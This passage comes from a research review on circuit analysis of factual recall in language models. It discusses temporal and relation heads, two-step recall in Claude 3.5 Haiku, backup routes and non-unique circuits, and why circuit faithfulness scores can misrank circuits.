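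A few attention heads appeared in almost all the circuits for time-dependent facts and in none of the others. These heads, which the researchers call *temporal heads*, attend strongly to the subject and to phrases such as "In 1999". The table gives the average probability of the right answer, in per cent, before and after ablating them. The last column gives scores on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

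| Model | Heads ablated | Time-dependent facts | Unchanging facts | TriviaQA (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | L15H0 and L18H3 | 29.7 → 25.6 | 61.8 → 61.7 | 55.4 → 54.9 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | L17H15 | 22.4 → 19.8 | 62.7 → 62.6 | 49.7 → 49.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | L10H13 | 35.4 → 26.0 | 59.8 → 60.6 | 46.8 → 46.2 |

The effect is fairly specific. Without these heads, Llama 2 often named someone who was president in a different year, so it still recalled something about the country's presidents but was worse at picking the right one. The unchanging facts are a somewhat weak control, since the colour of a fruit has little in common with a presidency. Unchanging facts about the same countries and people would be a better comparison, though the small effect on TriviaQA partly reduces this concern.

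Ablating the temporal heads removed only 12–27% of the original probability, so most of the recall of time-dependent facts doesn't depend on them. With a looser criterion for selecting heads, Park and colleagues found several more in Llama 2, which they call backup heads. The temporal heads also appeared when the prompt referred to a year indirectly, for example as the year of the Athens Olympics, but they mattered less.

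They also tested whether the heads could correct a wrong answer. They saved the output of L18H3 on prompts where Llama 2 gave the right answer for a year, and added it to a run on a prompt where the model got that year wrong. In one example, the model's answer to a question about Russia's president changed from Vladimir Putin to Dmitry Medvedev, who was president that year. L18H3 had the highest success rate of any head in the model. The head evidently carries information about the year that later layers can use, but this doesn't show that its weights store who was president in which year.

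The circuits are harder to assess. In Llama 2, they averaged 87 edges for time-dependent facts and 110 for the others. They scored 55 and 67 respectively on a scale devised for the study, where 100 means that the circuit does at least as well as the full model. The scale isn't linear, so a score of 55 doesn't mean that the circuit keeps 55% of the model's performance.

The evidence for relation heads in larger models comes from probes. Popovič and Färber gave Llama 3 models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 a sentence with two names left blank. They recorded what each head added to the residual stream just before the model filled in the second name, and trained probes to identify the relation between the two names. With five relations to choose from and five examples of each, the probes were right 90–91% of the time, compared with 75–87% for probes on the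 combined attention output.

When the probes could use only what the heads had read from the first name, accuracy fell to about 65%. Much of the information about the relation must come from other words, which is consistent with some heads attending to the words that express it. With 16 relations, the results varied widely. In Llama 3.1 8B, the F1 score was 99% for the constellation a star belongs to but 40% for "part of". Probes tended to be more precise for relations where they relied on fewer heads.

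These results show that single heads carry information about the relation in models far larger than GPT-2 medium. Popovič and Färber did not ablate the heads, so the results don't establish that the models use this information for recall.

### Does the design of attention matter more than size?

Many newer models use *grouped-query attention*, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values to save memory, instead of each having its own as in standard multi-head attention. The version of EAP-IG that Park and colleagues used didn't support this, so they left Llama 3 8B out of their main analysis, although a rough check found two temporal heads in that model too. Punzo and colleagues have since run EAP-IG on newer models such as Qwen 3 4B.

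Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that grouped-query attention makes circuits easier to find. He compared three Pythia models, which have standard attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which have grouped-query attention. In each model, he ablated attention heads one at a time, always choosing the most damaging, until accuracy on factual questions fell by 80%. The table gives the number of heads this took, both for all the facts each model could recall and for only those that every model in its family could recall.

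| Model | All facts the model knew | Facts the whole family knew |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 1 |

(The text of the paper gives eight heads for Qwen2.5-0.5B, which conflicts with its own table.)

The difference between the families is large, but the comparison isn't quite fair. In a model with grouped-query attention, ablating one shared set of keys and values affects every query head that uses it. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads and two shared sets per layer, so ablating one set disrupts half the layer's attention. Ablating a head in Pythia-1.4B removes only a sixteenth of the layer's attention. A fairer test would ablate equal shares of a layer's attention in both models.

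The single head in the larger Qwen models is also unlikely to belong to a circuit for facts. It is in layer 0, and in both models ablating a layer-0 head also ruined performance on working out which of two people receives a gift. Attention in the first layer probably does some general processing that nearly every later computation needs. Such a head, like the edge from the embedding to the first MLP, can be necessary for recall without explaining much about how the model recalls facts.

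Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data, training methods and tokenizers, and that isolating the effect of attention would require matched models. Some evidence already suggests that attention design isn't the whole explanation. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* applied causal tracing and related tests to 17 models of up to 14 billion parameters. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 both use grouped-query attention, but recall depended mainly on early MLPs in most of the Llama models and more on early attention in Qwen. MLP size, number of heads and vocabulary size didn't account for the difference either.

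Even the contrast between Llama and Qwen depends on the test. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, restoring the output of early attention layers recovered much of the right answer's probability, and blocking early attention removed many of the words associated with the subject. But the benefit of restoring a state fell by only 8% when the researchers then cut off the attention layer that had seemed most important, compared with 84% when they cut off the corresponding MLP layer. They suggest that information can get around a blocked attention layer by other paths. So early attention seems to matter more in Qwen than in GPT-2, but neither study establishes why, and the MLPs remain important in both models.

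### Two-step recall in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The most detailed circuit for recall in a large model comes from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model first works out that the state is Texas or has memorised a connection between Dallas and Austin.

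The researchers made an attribution graph using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, and manually grouped features with related meanings. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. The Texas and capital groups then both promote "Austin". The Dallas features also connect directly to "Austin", so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two steps.

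To test this in the model itself, the researchers set each group of features to a negative multiple of its normal activation. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features that promote capitals, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the features that promote capitals made the model output something other than a capital.

They then inhibited the Texas features in the Dallas run and activated the California features from a run on the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The model answered "Sacramento", which suggests it combined the new state with the request for a capital, as it had with Texas. If the California features had only promoted words associated with California, the model could plausibly have answered "Los Angeles". Similar swaps worked with places that aren't US states, but some required a stronger intervention.

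This is better evidence of two-step recall than Yao and colleagues had for GPT-2, where the circuits for combined and single questions only overlapped. It shows that the answer depends on the intermediate state, but not which weights link Texas to Austin. The shortcut from Dallas to Austin might also help explain why GPT-2 could often answer a two-step question after Yao and colleagues deleted the words for the first step.

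Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are cases where it worked. Even then, the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. The Dallas graph, like other attribution graphs, relies on an imperfect copy of the MLPs and can't show why attention moves information about Dallas to where it is needed. The way the interventions hold features fixed in earlier layers also guarantees some of their agreement with the graph, so the researchers put most weight on changes in the model's final output.

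Others have since found the intermediate step in open models, using many more prompts. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model group the features in graphs from Gemma 2 2B. They used 100 questions about capitals, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country, and the language model identified a group for that step in 97 of them. Setting the group's activation to zero lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling it raised that probability, even for questions Gemma had got wrong. This test is less specific than the swap, because stronger Texas features might promote "Austin" along with other words about Texas.

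*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traces 50 questions about state capitals through individual MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, without a transcoder. The researchers grouped the neurons by role and tested them by scaling their activations. Llama 3.1 8B appears to be the largest model of known size in which anyone has tested a circuit for facts by intervention. Claude 3.5 Haiku may well be larger, but Anthropic hasn't published its size. The causal tracing of models with up to 14 billion parameters altered layers, not circuits. Venkatesh also cites 2023 circuit research on Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, but that work was about how the model picks the letter of a multiple-choice answer.

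The work of training transcoders and interpreting attribution graphs is a bigger obstacle to studying larger models than computing power. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which studies planning rather than facts, computing a graph took seconds for the smallest Qwen3 model and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter one.

### Which of the 2024 claims have other researchers repeated?

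Few of these studies set out to replicate the original experiments, so most of the support is indirect.

| Claim by Yao and colleagues | Later evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A small part of the graph can recall facts by itself | Ou and colleagues needed 9–25% of the edges in GPT-2 models; the small circuits of Park and colleagues reproduced the model's behaviour only in part | Partly repeated, but not at the original size |
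| Mover and relation heads contribute to recall | Ou and colleagues found both in GPT-2; Popovič and Färber found information about relations in single heads of larger models | Repeated in small models, untested by ablation in larger ones |
| Two-step questions use the components for each step | Lindsey and colleagues and Patel and colleagues changed the intermediate step and the answer changed | Supported by stronger evidence from other methods |
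| Circuits can beat the full model by removing noise | Huang and colleagues show an example, from a search that favoured the right answer | Not repeated systematically |
| Falsehoods arise when a mover head selects the wrong information | Huang and colleagues link errors to low attention to the distinguishing token | Related evidence only |
| Worked examples bring new heads into the circuit | None found | Apparently no attempt to repeat it |
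| A relation and its reverse share mover heads | None found | Apparently no attempt to repeat it |

The claim about circuit size has held up least well, and it matters most for whether a fact has a location. A circuit with a quarter of a model's edges could still be a correct account of what recall requires, but it would do little to locate any particular fact.

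## Does each fact have one circuit of its own?

Calling a circuit "the circuit" for a fact assumes that the model has only one way to recall that fact, and that the circuit is specific to that fact rather than used for many tasks. Yao and colleagues report one circuit per relation and don't report how much circuits for unrelated questions overlap, so their results can't test either assumption. Later work casts doubt on both assumptions.

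### Backup routes to a fact

When researchers disable part of a language model, other parts sometimes compensate, which is called *self-repair*. Hochman and colleagues cite two early examples. Wang and colleagues (2022) found that GPT-2 has *backup heads*, which do little in a normal run but take over when the heads that usually copy the right name are disabled. McGrath and colleagues (2023) described a similar response to the loss of an important head or layer, which they called the *hydra effect*.

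Self-repair makes ablation results harder to interpret. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit for "French", and ablating it causes a later head to add 2 more than usual. The logit falls by only 1, so the first head looks less important than a head that adds 2 and has no backup.

Hochman and colleagues looked for backup routes in the part of recall where the model processes the subject. One of their prompts is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes with "German". To find where this processing ends, they *lock* the subject's state by taking the vectors at "Angela Merkel" after one layer and feeding them unchanged into every later layer at the same positions. If the model still answers "German", it didn't need the later layers to process the subject any further. In this example, locking first works at layer 9.

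A second operation, *isolate*, tests whether the model needs all the layers up to that point. The experimenters choose a few layers and pass Merkel's vectors directly from one to the next, starting with the embedding. The layers in between receive vectors from a run about Bill Gates, for whom the answer is "English". Later words in the prompt therefore can't pick up information about Merkel from the skipped layers.

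The search for a small set of layers starts at the embedding and skips as far ahead as it can without changing the model's answer. Skipping to layer 5 changes the answer from "German" to "English", but skipping to layer 4 does not, so layer 4 is added to the path. From there the search can skip to layer 8. It continues until locking the subject's state preserves the answer. To look for a second route, the researchers repeated the search but allowed the path to end in a later layer.

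They did this for 2,000 facts in each of two models. The search found a different path for 80.1% of the facts in Llama 3.1 8B and 82.7% in Qwen3 8B.

| | Llama, primary path | Llama, alternative path | Qwen, primary path | Qwen, alternative path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length, counting the embedding | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
| Average layer where the path ends | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |

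In Qwen, 78.6% of the primary paths skip at least one layer. In Llama, 33.1% do, so most of its primary paths are the first few layers in order.

The alternative paths show that later layers can process the subject well enough for recall, but not that the model stores the fact twice. The two paths must differ but may share some layers, and a layer might be on a path because it converts information into a usable form, not because it stores the fact. Hochman and colleagues also say it is unclear whether models use the alternative paths in normal runs.

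The location of these paths also depends on the experiment. When the researchers gave the skipped layers Merkel's most recent state instead of Bill Gates's, the alternative paths in Llama ended at layer 17.73 on average instead of 13.93, though their length hardly changed. For about a third of the prompts in each model, the start of the primary path also worked when joined to the end of the alternative one. The models seem to have many partly interchangeable routes rather than one main route and one backup.

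### Two circuits with almost no edges in common

Hochman and colleagues treated whole layers as steps, which is much coarser than a circuit. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for alternative circuits made of individual edges in GPT-2. Like Edge Pruning, their method learns which edges to keep, but it sets the signal on every other edge to zero. After finding one circuit, they search again with a penalty for reusing its edges:

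$$\text{loss} = L_{\text{task}} + a\,L_{\text{size}} + b\,L_{\text{remainder}} + c\,L_{\text{reuse}}$$

The first term rewards doing the task, and the second rewards using few edges. The third rewards circuits whose removal makes the rest of the model fail, and the last penalizes overlap. The constants $a$, $b$ and $c$ weight the last three terms.

On the task where John gives something to Mary and the model must predict "Mary", researchers found two circuits that both chose the right name every time. One had 1,158 edges, the other had 1,289, and they shared 96. Their *Jaccard overlap*, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one, was 4.1%. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges. On eight other tasks, mostly about grammar, the overlap between pairs of circuits was 5–11%.

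The penalty is only one reason for the low overlap. The researchers ran 20 searches on the name task without the penalty, changing only the random starting point. Of the 6,560 edges that appeared in at least one of the resulting circuits, 20 appeared in all of them.

Chen and colleagues argue that this differs from self-repair because the circuits are active in normal runs, not only after damage. But they tested each circuit with the rest of the model switched off, which doesn't show how much the circuit contributes in normal runs. Another result suggests that the circuits aren't independent. Without the first circuit's edges, the rest of the model chose the right name only 46% of the time, about as often as guessing would, even though it still contained all but 96 of the second circuit's edges. Either those 96 edges are essential, or other components interfere with the second circuit when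 the first is missing.

Part of the explanation may be that the test is easy to pass. Suppose four edges add 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the right name's lead over the wrong one, and a total of 5 is enough. The first and last edges reach 5, and so do the middle two, although the pairs share no edges. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that if contributions add up approximately and the right answer has some margin, a large network will have many different sets of edges that give the same answer.

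A stricter score reduces the number of circuits that qualify. When the researchers ran Edge Pruning on the name task and scored only the choice between names, the two least similar circuits overlapped by 6.4%. When the circuit had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, the lowest overlap was 34%. ACDC's results also varied with the order in which it tested heads within a layer. With resample ablation, 174 of the 608 edges that appeared in any circuit appeared in every circuit. With zero ablation, 302 of 6,951 edges appeared in every circuit.

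This matters for knowledge circuits because Yao and colleagues used ACDC with zero ablation and scored only the probability of the right answer. A second search for the capital-city circuit might well return many edges that the first did not. Chen and colleagues didn't study facts, so we don't know how many edges would differ.

Their experiments also show how testing edges one at a time can go wrong. They found a chain of three edges, through the first MLP and one attention head, that chose the right name 86.7% of the time with everything else switched off. Removing any one of these edges from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher, so an accuracy test on single edges would discard all three, even though removing any two reduced accuracy to about 31%.

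### Could a better search find the true circuit?

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked every possibility in small networks and found that several circuits passed the tests, so imperfect methods can't be the only reason this happens in those networks. They call an explanation of a network *identifiable* if it is the only one that passes the tests researchers have set. The term comes from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data allow only one set of values for its parameters.

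Their main example is a network trained to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers ran every possible subnetwork by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

They then asked how each of these circuits computed XOR, which can be built from simpler operations in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A". They looked for every assignment of logical operations to neurons that matched the neurons' activations. Each circuit had about 536 such assignments on average, so even someone who knew the right circuit couldn't tell from these tests which algorithm it used.

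The count of 85 probably overstates the variety, because a circuit with one unnecessary connection added counts as a new circuit. Méloux and colleagues also found that the number of explanations fell when they trained a network on several logical operations at once, at least for up to four. Language models perform a huge number of tasks, so they may have fewer alternative explanations than a network that only computes XOR. But the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five.

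These results show that reproducing the output perfectly isn't enough to identify a mechanism, even with an exhaustive search. They don't establish how many circuits a language model has for a fact.

### Do circuits for different tasks differ?

A circuit could be specific to its task without being the only one that performs it. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested for this specificity on six tasks in five models of up to 4 billion parameters. The tasks included addition, Boolean logic, the name task and two sets of school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of heads and MLPs with the highest EAP-IG scores. A task's circuit was the set of components selected for at least half the examples.

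Circuits for different tasks had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56. In the two Gemma 2 models, the overlap between any two tasks ranged from 0.62 to 1.00, and the circuits for Boolean logic and the name task were identical.

The Gemma result is less surprising given how few MLPs there are. The components are 208 attention heads and 26 MLPs, and in these models nearly all of the top 10%, about 24 components, were MLPs. Any two sets of 24 MLPs chosen from 26 must share at least 22, which gives an overlap of at least 0.85. At this level of detail, the method mostly shows that MLPs matter in general.

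An ablation experiment gives better evidence. Li and Subramani measured how much more a task suffers from the loss of its own circuit than from the loss of another task's:

$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_{A}^{A} - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_{A}^{B}$$

Here $\Delta_A^B$ is the fall in accuracy on task $A$ after ablating the circuit for task $B$. The average gap was 0.7 percentage points, so ablating the addition circuit, for example, typically did no more harm to addition than ablating another task's circuit. Ablating the circuits usually did much more damage than ablating random components of the same types, so the circuits were important, but not to any particular task.

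The researchers repeated the experiment with single MLP neurons. These circuits hardly overlapped, except between the two sets of science questions, and the average gap was 29.4 points. But the neurons also varied from one example to the next. In the median case, the neurons in a task's circuit made up 3.9% of the top-scoring neurons for an individual example, compared with 88.6% for heads and MLPs. Sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B behaved much like neurons.

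Which circuit was found also depended heavily on the method. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, another gradient-based method. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, much less than the 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks.

Their circuits are sets of components, whereas knowledge circuits are sets of edges. Many tasks could need the same general components, such as MLPs, but connect them differently. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) provide some evidence of this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They built circuits in Llama 3.1 8B from the top 5% of edges for addition and for *entity binding*, in which the prompt lists the object in each box and the model has to name the object in one of them. The addition circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on entity binding, and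 the entity binding circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.12 on addition.

None of this research compares circuits for recalling different relations. The nearest evidence is in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (Zheng and Shi, 2026), which studies a related error in Llama 3.1 8B. A model becomes more likely to answer "Tokyo" when given the prompt "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". For each of 19 relations, Zheng and Shi searched for 80 attention heads whose ablation would restore the model's preference for the right answer.

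Heads found using one relation worked best on that relation, but many also helped with others. On a recovery score where 1 means that ablation fully undoes the effect of the misleading sentence, heads found separately for each relation averaged 1.40, and a single set found using a mixture of relations scored 1.46. A researcher who studied only capitals could easily have mistaken the shared heads for part of a capitals circuit. But the shared heads affect copying from the prompt, and the heads that recall facts may be more specific to one relation.

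### The same task in different words

Even within one task, a circuit may depend on how the prompts are worded. Rai and colleagues created 32 variants of four tasks, including the name task and addition, by changing things like sentence structure or the number of people mentioned. They built a circuit for each variant and tested it on other variants.

In 43 of 136 comparisons, each circuit worked on the other's variant. In 86, only one did, and in 7, neither did. For example, a Qwen2.5 7B circuit for finding the first item in a list of boxes had a faithfulness of 0.93, but this fell to 0.27 when the question was about the eighth item. Median edge overlap was 0.45 when neither circuit worked on the other's variant and 0.54 when both did, so overlap alone is a poor guide to whether a circuit will work on new prompts.

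A search over a mix of prompts can find a faithful circuit without revealing that it combines several mechanisms. When Rai and colleagues built one circuit from equal numbers of addition and entity-binding prompts, it scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. It did at least as well as the circuits built separately for each task, neither of which worked on the other task. Almost all of its edges were also in at least one of the separate circuits. A relation-wide knowledge circuit could likewise be faithful while combining several mechanisms, such as one for well-known countries and another for obscure ones.

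They suggest clustering the examples by which edges score highest before searching for circuits. This always separated examples from different tasks. It also separated the variants in the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, but for other pairs the resulting circuits weren't consistently more distinct than those from random groups.

Another solution is to build a circuit for a single prompt, as Yao and colleagues did for France. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, did this for multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, using Llama 3.2 1B. They measured success with a version of faithfulness that also penalises circuits for exceeding the model's score. In terms of the usual faithfulness $F$, it is

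$$1 - \min(|1 - F|,\, 1)$$

so circuits with $F = 0.9$ and $F = 1.1$ both score 0.9.

EAP-IG did badly on single questions, needing about 200,000 edges, over half the model's edges, to reach an average score of 0.6. Wu and Barez then had another language model reword each question nine times. They used EAP-IG to build a circuit from the original and each rewording, tested all ten circuits on the original question and kept the best. The circuits chosen this way needed only 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the model's edges, to reach the same score.

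Some of that improvement may be luck, since the best of ten attempts will usually beat a single attempt. Wu and Barez examined this on one example of the name task, using 500-edge circuits. They found 66 edges that appeared in every circuit for the prompt and its variants, and also in a circuit built from 1,000 prompts. So many small circuits would have almost no edges in common by chance, which suggests that the search finds variants of something shared. But most edges in each circuit weren't among these 66, and the evidence for a shared core comes mainly from one prompt.

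### Can overlap predict when a skill will transfer?

If circuits depend so much on wording, the overlap between them might indicate whether a model can apply a skill to a new kind of prompt. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*. They gave 13 models (0.6 to 32 billion parameters) the same sums in digits and in words. Median accuracy was 87.4% with digits, 36.4% with English words, 17.9% with Spanish words and 6.8% with Italian words.

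For each format, the researchers found the 1% of MLP neurons that most influenced the model's own answers, right or wrong. The neurons for English words had an average overlap of 0.145 with those for digits, compared with 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian. Models with more overlap also tended to be more accurate, with correlations of 0.75 for English, 0.58 for Spanish and 0.47 for Italian. The Italian correlation was not statistically significant with so few models.

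Within most models, sums that relied more on the neurons for digits were more likely to be right. This helps to address the possibility that better models have both higher accuracy and more overlap, without one explaining the other. When a model barely used these neurons, it almost always got the answer wrong, but using them didn't guarantee success. The overlap therefore predicts failure better than success. The model's uncertainty about its answer predicted errors about as well as the overlap did in English, and better in the other two languages.

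Something similar could help explain why a model recalls a fact when prompted with a statement but not with a list. If the list prompt hardly engages the components that the statement does, that would suggest the model has the fact but fails to retrieve it. De Varda and colleagues didn't test this, and their method needs a kind of prompt that the model already handles well.

### What "the circuit for a fact" can mean

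Given these results, a phrase like "the circuit for official languages" is best understood as shorthand for a set of edges. That set is enough to produce certain answers to certain prompts when a particular signal replaces whatever the other edges carry. Another set might do the same, and tasks unrelated to languages might need some of the same edges.

How much it matters whether a fact has one circuit of its own depends on what the circuit is used for. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation can be useful for predicting or controlling a network even if it isn't the only one. For example, the neurons for arithmetic help predict errors even though they aren't unique. But someone who wants to stop a model from recalling a fact has to account for every route to it, and someone who claims that a fact is located in a circuit has to show that the circuit isn't just general machinery.

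For the France circuit, this would mean repeating the search with different settings and wordings to see whether components such as L14H7 keep appearing. It would also mean testing the circuit on France's currency and on other countries' languages, and checking whether the model can still answer "French" after the circuit is ablated. If L14H7 kept appearing but was just as important for France's currency, it would reliably help GPT-2 recall facts about France, but it would not be where the model stores the fact about France's language.

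## Can a circuit's faithfulness score be trusted?

A faithfulness test replaces the signals from components outside a circuit, but this also changes what happens inside it. Each head or MLP in the circuit may get most of its input from those outside components, so replacing their signals can give it an input it would never receive in a normal run. This changes its output, and therefore the input to every later component in the circuit.

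Suppose a neuron promotes "French" when its input exceeds 5. On a prompt about France, a head in the circuit contributes 2 and components outside the circuit contribute 4, as they do on most prompts, so the neuron is active. Zero ablation removes the 4, and the circuit fails even though it contains the part that responds to France. Mean ablation replaces the 4 with an average of about 4, so the circuit works. Resampling replaces it with the contribution from another prompt, so the result depends on that prompt. If the outside components contribute only 2.5 there, the total is 4.5 and the circuit fails again.

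A worse circuit could score higher on this test. A circuit that left out the head but included an edge that contributes 6 on every prompt would produce "French" under zero ablation without using any information about France.

### The 2024 warning

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed how much the score depends on the test in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. They list six choices in designing the test, including what to replace a signal with, whether to replace whole components or single edges, and whether to do so at every token position. Seven earlier studies each used a different combination of these choices.

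"Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust" retested a well-known GPT-2 circuit for predicting the name "Mary" in sentences where John gives something to Mary. The original test replaced the outputs of whole components with averages at particular token positions, and the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. Replacing individual connections between components instead raised the median score to well over 100%. Scores generally fell when the test used values from another prompt instead of averages, or made replacements at every token position. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below zero.

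A circuit's measured accuracy can depend heavily on whether the test keeps whole components or only selected edges. If a test keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit, it keeps many edges that the search didn't select. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied 75 circuits for copying repeated sequences in Pythia models and found that this raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. When the test kept only those edges, circuits found with rare tokens and circuits found with common tokens worked on each other's prompts, although their edges differed.

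A faithfulness score also depends on whether the ratios are averaged across prompts or a single ratio is calculated from the totals. Suppose the full model's lead for the right answer is 6 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's leads are 5.4 and 0.6. The ratios are 0.9 and 6, which average 3.45, but the ratio of the totals is 6.0/6.1, or 0.98. In Miller and colleagues' data, a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of per cent. When the full model shows little effect on a prompt, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) attributes extreme scores to the metric, not to major defects in the circuit. Using totals avoids these extreme scores but can hide prompts on which the circuit fails.

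One of the circuits that Miller and colleagues retested, in Pythia-2.8B, recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Its accuracy was 0% with resampling, far lower than with mean ablation and below the 33% that guessing would give. The replacement signals came from prompts about athletes in other sports, so they carried information that favoured a wrong answer. The result doesn't refute the conclusion of the researchers who found this circuit, because they wanted to know where recall happens, not to identify every edge it needs. But it shows that a replacement prompt about another subject can push the model towards a wrong answer as well as remove the fact being tested.

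The right circuit depends on the kind of ablation, even when researchers know exactly what a network computes. Miller and colleagues use this to explain why ACDC had seemed to do poorly with resampling on transformers compiled from known programs. In one of these transformers, an edge carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same in both prompts. Resampling preserves this information, so a search that uses resampling is right to drop the edge. Zero ablation destroys it, which makes the edge necessary. When they compared each search with the edges needed under the same kind of ablation, ACDC and two other methods recovered the circuits perfectly.

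### When the worse circuit scores higher

A score that varies with the method could still be useful if it ranked circuits correctly. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* by comparing pairs of circuits of equal size, so that neither could do better just by keeping more of the model.

They gave each circuit two scores. Faithfulness, $F$, measures how close the circuit's output probabilities are to the full model's on 100 prompts, using KL divergence. The other score, $Q$, is the share of answers on 100 new prompts that match the full model's, including its mistakes. The researchers varied the ablation for $F$ but always used resampling for $Q$, with signals from three other prompts for each test prompt. If $B$ is the circuit with the higher $Q$ and $W$ is the other, faithfulness *misranks* the pair when

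$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad \text{but} \quad F(W) > F(B)$$

Four of the tasks have published circuits in language models: the name task, completing a Python docstring, predicting the letters of an acronym, and completing the dates of a war with a later year (Greater-Than, for which $Q$ counts valid years instead of matching answers). The other ten tasks use InterpBench, a set of small semi-synthetic transformers with known mechanisms.

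Geng and colleagues made variants of known circuits by replacing anywhere from one component to 75% of them with components from outside the circuit. On the Greater-Than task, ranking the variants by faithfulness put 4.4% of pairs in the wrong order under resampling. Under zero ablation it put 53.4% in the wrong order, which is about as bad as random guessing. In the misranked pairs under zero ablation, the variant with the higher faithfulness score was worse by 25.5 percentage points on average.

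Zero ablation is sometimes more reliable than mean ablation. In a comparison of the published name circuit with its variants, faithfulness misranked 33.9% of pairs under mean ablation and 3.9% under zero ablation.

They then ran four search methods 30 times on each task, with the circuit size fixed. For the four language-model tasks, the table gives the percentage of misranked pairs among circuits found by the same method. The number in parentheses is how many percentage points worse the higher-scoring circuit was, on average, in those pairs. The Edge-SP method learns which edges to keep.

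| Search method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9 (1.8) | 23.1 (2.6) | 44.1 (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4 (1.1) | 46.2 (1.5) | 37.6 (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6 (0.9) | 25.2 (1.3) | 39.9 (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2 (2.0) | 18.8 (4.3) | 42.9 (11.8) |

Changing the faithfulness formula didn't help much. Under resampling, KL divergence misranked 18.0% of all these pairs, logit difference 16.4%, and probability difference 17.6%.

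To test whether altered inputs cause the misranking, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs with a difference in $Q$ of at least half a point. They kept the circuits fixed but restored normal signals to some of the connections outside them. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections of connections, then used new prompts to test the selections that corrected the ranking. Restoring connections corrected the ranking in 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that used resampling. For 60 pairs, it was enough to restore about 5% of the groups of connections, typically those leading into a single component.

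This is good evidence that the altered inputs contribute to the problem. It would be stronger if a comparison showed that the same search seldom reverses correct rankings, since 50 attempts give it many chances to change a ranking. The researchers acknowledge that the restored signals might also carry information the circuit can't compute by itself.

### How serious is misranking?

Many of the differences in the table are small. With 100 prompts and three sets of replacement signals, a single answer accounts for a third of a percentage point on most of these tasks. The average difference of 1.1 points for EAP-IG under resampling is therefore about three answers out of 300. EAP-IG's circuits for Greater-Than averaged 99.7%, so they differed very little. Some of these reversals are probably due to chance, and picking the wrong circuit would often make little difference.

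$Q$ is also open to question as the standard of comparison. It is another test that replaces the signals in the rest of the model, so a circuit might do well on it because it is robust to resampling. When faithfulness under zero ablation disagrees with $Q$, the disagreement partly reflects the difference between the two kinds of ablation. A circuit can also match the model's answers without using the same mechanism.

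The semi-synthetic models help with this problem because their mechanisms are known. In one of them, under zero ablation, an altered circuit scored higher on faithfulness than the known mechanism in 72% of comparisons, and those altered circuits were worse by 61 points on average. Neither chance nor the choice of $Q$ plausibly explains a gap that large.

It's less clear how far the results apply to factual recall, because none of the four language-model tasks requires recalling a fact about the world, and the models are GPT-2 small and a four-layer transformer. Factual recall might be affected more because it seems to use many components, or it might be affected less if a few strong signals determine the answer.

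### What this means for circuits found by zero ablation

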